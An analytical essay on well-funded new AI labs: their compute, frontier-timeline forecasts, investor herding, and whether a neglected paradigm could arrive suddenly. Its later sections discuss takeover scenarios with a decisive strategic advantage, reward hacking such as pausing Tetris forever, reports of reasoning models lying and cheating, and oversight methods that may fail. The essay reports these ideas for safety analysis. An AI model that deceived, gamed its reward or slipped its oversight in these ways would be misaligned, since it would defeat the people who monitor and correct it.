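The best available comparison of yearly spending is between Reflection and OpenAI. Reflection rents chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month, or $1.8 billion a year. OpenAI plans to spend roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026, about 28 times as much, although part of that will presumably go to serving customers. At the current rate, the rent alone would take about two and a half years to use up everything Reflection has raised.

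Radical says that computing makes up well over half of a typical neolab's spending, and that a guaranteed multi-year supply is now harder to get than money. FutureSearch's median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 0.9 gigawatts of computing capacity for Thinking Machines, 0.29 for Safe Superintelligence and 0.028 for AMI Labs. OpenAI is building towards about 10 gigawatts.

Testing a neglected idea costs much less than matching the leaders. Any of the seven labs could afford a run of 10²⁵ operations, at about $25 million. A run ten times larger, about the size of today's largest, would cost about $250 million. If final training took 10% to 23% of a neolab's research computing, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the lab would need $1.1 billion to $2.5 billion of research computing for one model of that size. Several of the seven could therefore pay for a fair trial of an unusual method,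 but not for many attempts at frontier scale.

A lab can be useful even if it is less likely to succeed than others. In the earlier example, five developers on one shared project had a 10% chance of finding a new method. Adding two independent labs with a 5% chance each would raise the field's chance to 19%, while adding two more labs to the shared project would leave it at 10%.

### When might they reach the frontier?

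FutureSearch asked the same four questions about six of the labs, leaving out Flapping Airplanes. The questions covered each lab's computing, capital, senior hires from the largest developers and the date of its first frontier model. A released model has to rank in the top five on a recognised index to count as frontier. If a lab releases nothing, reporting and independent experts have to establish that its system is in the same class.

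| Lab | Median date of first frontier model | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

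The forecasters gave four of the labs at least a one-in-ten chance of never producing a frontier model. The ranges are so wide that the order of the first three means very little. FutureSearch first published the article on the day Discovery Loop launched, before it had closed its funding round. The article gives reasons for each forecast, but the forecasts remain judgements, and no neolab has yet reached the frontier, so there is no result to check them against.

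FutureSearch, which helped write the timelines behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, forecasts superhuman capabilities around 2031. The article therefore predicts that OpenAI or Anthropic will build superintelligence before any neolab has "anything serious". On this view, anyone who invests in a neolab is betting that language models will stop improving and that AI systems will not soon speed up their own development.

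That does not follow for every investor. A fund can make money if a larger company buys a neolab for its staff, which is the middle scenario in Radical's report. Nvidia also profits when the labs it invests in buy its chips. Discovery Loop's investors are betting directly on automated AI research, which is the opposite of the view the author attributes to them.

### What a leaderboard leaves out

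The definition of a frontier model applies fairly to Reflection and Thinking Machines, because both compete using language models. Reflection's Beam scored 30 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, when a model needed 54 to place fifth. Thinking Machines' Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, ranked thirteenth when it was released.

The same definition could give the wrong answer for AMI Labs. Suppose AMI released a world model that let a robot work reliably in unfamiliar kitchens. The model might be the best in the world at this and still have no score on an index based on written questions. Experts could judge the model if AMI kept it private, but if AMI released it, it would be judged by its leaderboard position. AMI's median of 2039 is therefore partly a forecast of when the company will develop a kind of model it doesn't currently plan to make.

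FutureSearch acknowledges the problem, describing AMI's approach as "invisible to a text-only leaderboard" and saying that Ineffable's late date is not a verdict on Silver's ambition. A fairer question would be how either lab's system compares with the best one built on a language model at a task chosen in advance, such as controlling an unfamiliar robot. Otherwise, leaderboards could discourage the approaches that investors say they want to fund, since a lab whose progress does not appear in the scores has less to show when it next needs money.

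### Different ideas or the same people?

Investors may be backing well-known researchers more than their ideas. Radical wrote that Safe Superintelligence attracted money because of the people it had assembled, its goal and the investors willing to follow, rather than anything it had demonstrated. More than 40 neolab founders came from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs in Radical's comparison combined.

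Leonis describes neolab pricing as something like an auction for researchers who leave large companies. A founder's record helps set the first price, and a prominent recruit or a large supply of computing power can raise it. Strong investor demand in one round then helps justify a higher price in the next. This resembles an informational cascade, because each investor treats the others' enthusiasm as evidence while the public evidence about the research hardly changes. Soha reported that the valuation under discussion for Discovery Loop rose from about $10 billion to $50 billion within weeks of its launch. The company had no product, and it did not disclose the valuation when it closed the round, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026).

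Backing well-known researchers can still be sensible. Leonis estimates that only a few thousand people could credibly lead a training run near the frontier, so having led one is evidence of a rare ability. Fame can also help an unpopular idea get funded, so herding toward famous researchers does less harm when they disagree with one another. LeCun and Silver disagree with the mainstream, and an unknown researcher with the same views would probably have struggled to raise $1 billion.

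Flapping Airplanes is a partial exception. Spector was a 25-year-old doctoral student when he raised his first $180 million, and the company prefers to recruit newcomers rather than famous researchers. But it had well-known supporters. Dean was an early investor, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was an adviser.

Several of the labs also share investors. LeCun and World Labs founder Fei-Fei Li both invested in Discovery Loop, as did Alphabet, Dean's former employer. Nvidia has invested in 34 of the 119 labs in Leonis's count, more than any venture firm. Shared investors don't necessarily make the research alike. Nvidia has a reason to support many different methods that run on its chips, though it would presumably be less interested in one that worked best on a rival's hardware.

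Neolabs can also crowd into the same idea. In November 2026 two Stanford professors, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, launched Noeri with $110 million to work on self-improving AI (Dina, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*, 2026). Self-improvement is also Discovery Loop's main aim and one of the six research directions Radical identified among neolabs.

Researchers who leave the large companies sometimes return to one. Thinking Machines lost one founder to Meta in October 2025 and two more to OpenAI the following January. Leonis points out that start-ups such as Inflection, Adept and Character kept some value because larger companies wanted their staff, which limits investors' losses and makes them more willing to fund the next lab. But if a larger company hires a lab's researchers, they may go back to the methods they had left.

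## Would a neglected approach arrive suddenly, and would it matter for safety?

A neglected approach could surprise the field in two ways. It might beat the transformer only at a size nobody has tried, so that the first large run reveals a big lead. Or it might need so little computing that a small group could develop it unnoticed. Researchers have measured past gains that grew with scale, which makes a surprise at large scale plausible. The argument that a small group could succeed depends more on judgements about the human brain.

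Whether a neglected approach would arrive suddenly or gradually is part of an older debate about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread more widely, and thought the continuous version more likely.

### How large would the first visible lead be?

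Take again the invented alternative that starts out ten times less efficient than the transformer and breaks even at 10²³ operations. Beyond that point its lead is

lead = (C / 10²³)^0.25

where C is the transformer's compute. Suppose developers tried the alternative at 10²³, found that it only matched the transformer, and lost interest. The first lead anyone sees depends on the size of the next test.

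| Size of the next test (illustration) | First lead seen | First lead if the power were 0.5 | Cost of the transformer's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.8 | 3.2 | $2.5 million |
| 10²⁵ | 3.2 | 10 | $25 million |
| 10²⁶ | 5.6 | 32 | $250 million |
| 10²⁷ | 10 | 100 | $2.5 billion |

If someone tests the alternative at every tenfold increase in training compute, its first lead is a factor of 1.8, an ordinary improvement. If nobody tries it again before 10²⁷, its first lead is tenfold. A large company can afford regular testing. One run at every tenfold step from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁴ would cost about $2.8 million per design. Testing 50 designs would cost $140 million, or about 3% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, although careful tuning would cost more.

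But only the company that runs a test gets the warning. If it keeps the result private and goes straight from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, everyone else still sees a large lead appear at once. That lead would be more than tenfold, because the alternative's advantage keeps growing. A transformer would need about 2 × 10²⁸ operations to match an alternative that used the full 10²⁷. If the largest runs were growing fivefold a year, that gap would equal almost two years of growth.

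Researchers can also find such a gain while it is still small. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, suggests that researchers corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size fairly soon after the mistake began to matter, so the first visible gain was modest.

A long delay makes the eventual jump larger but also easier to notice. Forethought points out that a method worth a factor of 3 today might be worth 100 if someone discovered it later, when developers had more compute. By its figures, the transformer's gain over the LSTM rose from about 6 to 28 as compute grew a hundredfold. At that rate, compute would have to grow about 36,000-fold to turn a factor of 3 into 100. Forethought also suggests that if nobody had built a transformer before 2026, even a badly made one might then beat the LSTM by a factor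 of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-made one, and its merit would be obvious. This limits how long such a method can go unnoticed, provided that somebody tries it at large scale.

### Could developers switch their data centres over?

A better method would have an unusual head start today because revenue from language models and investment in them have already paid for computers it could use. If nobody had invented the transformer, companies might never have built so many data centres, since LSTMs gained less from extra compute.

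The switch would take time, partly because an unfamiliar design may run badly on chips that suit transformers. If it ran a fifth as many operations per second as a transformer, a tenfold cut in operations would only halve the chip time. Engineers could improve on that, but how quickly is a guess.

A neglected method also lacks years of small improvements, and Byrnes offers a rough way to estimate their size. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, whereas nanochat, a recent open project, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. He suggests that this 600-fold drop might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering. A new method that learned from text would start with the better hardware and data, together worth a factor of 48, but would still need its own improvements in algorithms and engineering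 to gain the remaining factor of 12.5.

If developers already know where to look, they might find those improvements in months instead of years, and the new approach would seem to advance suddenly. Byrnes thinks machine-learning researchers generally quickly get close to the limit of a method's efficiency. He estimates that core learning algorithms, apart from the transformer itself, have improved less than tenfold in total since 2018. He also says he is not an expert on training language models and that analogies of this kind are weak evidence.

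### A small group with a better idea

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the fullest argument for a sudden arrival, one that does not depend on data centres. It predicts that a small group will develop superintelligence, AI far better than people in nearly every domain, with a method other than language models. "Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise in ability.

His argument starts from the human cortex, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet the same design produced farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered. He thinks the algorithm's core is fairly simple.

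Byrnes then guesses that a system using such an algorithm could learn to perform at human level on about one gaming graphics chip, with a thousandth of the compute that companies used for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²², which would cost about $50,000 at the prices above, an amount that tens of thousands of groups could afford.

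His most unusual prediction is that once the new method does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to become superintelligent. By his account, *AI 2027* puts that work at millions of person-years. He expects this stage to take two years at most, and possibly a single training run.

Language models learn by imitating human writing, so they become useful long before they can work things out for themselves. A brain-like system would not have this shortcut. To impress people who already had language models, it would have to learn unfamiliar subjects unaided, and more speed, size and training would then take it past human ability. Byrnes compares this with AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and little more to go far beyond it. He therefore expects developers to still be experimenting when superintelligence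 arrives, with no earlier product on the market from which people could have seen it coming.

This conflicts with the crossing-curves account. If an approach works on one chip, the expense of large tests does not explain why people have overlooked it. If Byrnes is right, they have overlooked it because nobody has had the necessary idea, and testing known designs at larger sizes would not reveal the approach.

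The brain is good evidence that an efficient general learner can exist, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple enough for a few people to complete quickly once they have part of it. The compute figure comes from Byrnes's own views about what the brain calculates, and no one has built a system to check it. He also assumes that language models will never reach superintelligence, and says he does not argue for this in the post. Language models' rapid progress on unfamiliar puzzles since June 2025 counts somewhat against that assumption. He estimated that the new paradigm was "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

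### Would a weaker version come first?

Christiano argues that it is easier to build a somewhat worse version of something than the thing itself, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. Weaker systems would therefore transform the world before the strongest one appeared. His test for what he calls slow takeoff is whether the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that even this slow takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

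Nuclear weapons are the main exception Christiano accepts. A chain reaction dies out below a certain mass of fuel and grows explosively above it, so a bomb with slightly too little fuel produces no nuclear explosion. He thinks the best argument for an AI equivalent is the gap between chimpanzees and people, who have similar brains but very different achievements. But evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers would be trying to make even early versions useful.

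The historical record mostly supports Christiano. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that large technological jumps have been rare. It treats the start of progress on a new measure separately, because any measure that begins at zero has to leave zero once. That distinction is close to the crux of the disagreement. If a new paradigm competes on tasks language models already do, such as writing code, the record of steady progress is a fair guide. But Byrnes expects a new paradigm to be nearly useless until it can do something language models cannot.

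In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt applied Christiano's reasoning to a new paradigm. He expects its first versions to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain and to run on large clusters, possibly combined with language models. By Byrnes's figure, such a version would need about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or $50 million, to reach human level. A large company could see it working long before anyone trained one on a gaming chip. Greenblatt thinks that more than a year before the gaming-chip version, someone will have a system on a bigger cluster that automates large parts of AI research.

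Greenblatt also questioned the analogy with games. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, took less than three times as much compute to go from about the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. But its final version was larger and trained for longer, and he estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more compute. That would raise Byrnes's $50,000 to between $1.5 million and $15 million, which would slow a small group down but which a frontier developer could spend on one run.

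Another commenter argued that evolution improves things only in small steps, each useful in itself. If the brain's algorithm combines, say, 20 innovations, researchers who had found a few of them might have a weak AGI and still need years to find the rest. Someone replied with an analogy to the steam engine, which engineers developed through a series of cruder machines that worked. A person copying a modern engine piece by piece, however, may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The order in which researchers rediscover the brain's innovations could therefore matter as much as how the brain acquired them.

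Byrnes answered that he accepts there will be a long period of poor results, but expects it to come before the method looks impressive. He was also sceptical that developers could improve language models by adding parts of the brain's design, as they added linear attention to the transformer. He thinks the cortex is the essential part and that developers already know about the other parts, such as temporal difference learning. Greenblatt replied that nearly any method can learn something from human data, which would smooth its progress. Neither claim has been tested, because nobody has the algorithm yet.

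### A competitor that keeps improving

Any new approach has to beat the language models that exist when it is ready. If transformers became three times more efficient at every size while the hypothetical alternative did not improve, the break-even point would move from 10²³ to about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and the alternative's lead at 10²⁷ would fall from a factor of 10 to a factor of 4.4. A threefold gain would take about four years at the 30% a year that Byrnes estimates for core improvements. Better data and reinforcement learning have probably helped language models more than core improvements have, but a new architecture that also learned from text could use much of that work.

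Strong language models can also make a new paradigm's arrival look more abrupt. Byrnes notes that one will struggle to attract attention or money until it does things that language models can't. The better language models become, the more capable the new paradigm has to be before the public hears of it. A developer that tested such a method privately would have more warning.

Fast copying would shorten the first company's lead. Several rivals followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models within five months, which would be fast enough to catch up if a new method took two years to mature, but not if it matured in a single training run. Byrnes does not think copying would make the world safer even then, because once the method became known, thousands of groups could train their own versions. He also expects one of these systems to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to overpower every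 competitor on its own.

### Is it safer if every developer builds the same thing?

The similarity between developers could help safety because it makes their risks correlated. If five companies all build one kind of system, the world is in danger only if that kind is dangerous, whereas if they build five kinds, one dangerous kind may be enough. Companies that search independently are more likely to find a breakthrough, and also more likely to cause a disaster, because they try more kinds of system.

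Suppose each kind of system has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and any developer using a flawed kind suffers a failure.

| Outcome (illustration) | Five developers, one kind of system | Five developers, five independent kinds |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer's system fails | 5% | 23% |
| At least three fail | 5% | 0.1% |
| All five fail | 5% | Under 0.001% |

The average number of failures is the same in both columns. If a single failure would be an irreversible catastrophe, as Byrnes fears, the shared kind is more than four times safer. If a failure is damaging but recoverable, separate kinds are safer because some companies would still have working systems to investigate and respond with. Which case applies depends on how much harm one system could do, which is a matter of judgement.

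Sameness also helps safety researchers. Because nearly every leading model is a transformer, they can study one kind of network instead of several, including when they try to work out what a network calculates internally. If dividing safety research among five designs raised each design's risk of failure from 5% to 10%, the chance of at least one failure would rise from 23% to 41%, assuming the failures were independent.

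By this reasoning, the companies that add most to the search for new methods also add most to the risk. A neolab that trains another transformer adds less to both than one with a truly different approach. But shared designs have a drawback even when nothing fails. Language models already make many of the same mistakes, and they tend to grade models like themselves more generously. A company that uses a rival's model to check its own may therefore get a less independent opinion than it expects.

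### Would today's safety research still apply?

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that much of the reassurance people take from language models would not carry over. When a language model does something competent, he says, it is almost always because people would write something similar in that situation. In his invented example, a model's chance of producing a hard mathematical proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on people's preferences and 30% after reinforcement learning on checked answers. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for 95% of that improvement.

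A model trained to imitate human writing picks up some human decency, because people who write kindly are seldom hiding a plan to betray the reader. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to learn from a reward signal instead, choosing whatever plan it predicts will score well. Such a system could behave kindly only because kindness scored well at the time. It could also exploit a badly written reward, as a game-playing program did when it paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

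This comparison is less clear than it was because frontier developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning. Byrnes says this shift should increase concern about language models too, and cites users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. Some of the problems he expects from a new paradigm may therefore appear first in current language models, where researchers can study them.

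Other methods would need rebuilding. Tools for interpreting attention are of little use on a network without attention. Reading a model's written reasoning would not work on a system that plans with lists of numbers, as V-JEPA 2 does. Pre-release tests assume that a model's abilities stay roughly fixed, but Byrnes expects a brain-like system to keep learning, so it could fail a test and later work out the answer. He is also doubtful about using one AI system to supervise another. He recommends studying the brain now and developing test procedures before the new paradigm looks important.

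Limits on training compute would work well against a neglected approach that needs large scale to show its advantage, but poorly against one that needs little compute. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. Forethought argues that such a cap is more effective if most gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for past improvements in pretraining. At that cap, the hypothetical alternative would be only 1.8 times better than the transformer. Byrnes estimates that the brain-like system he describes would need a fiftieth of the permitted compute.
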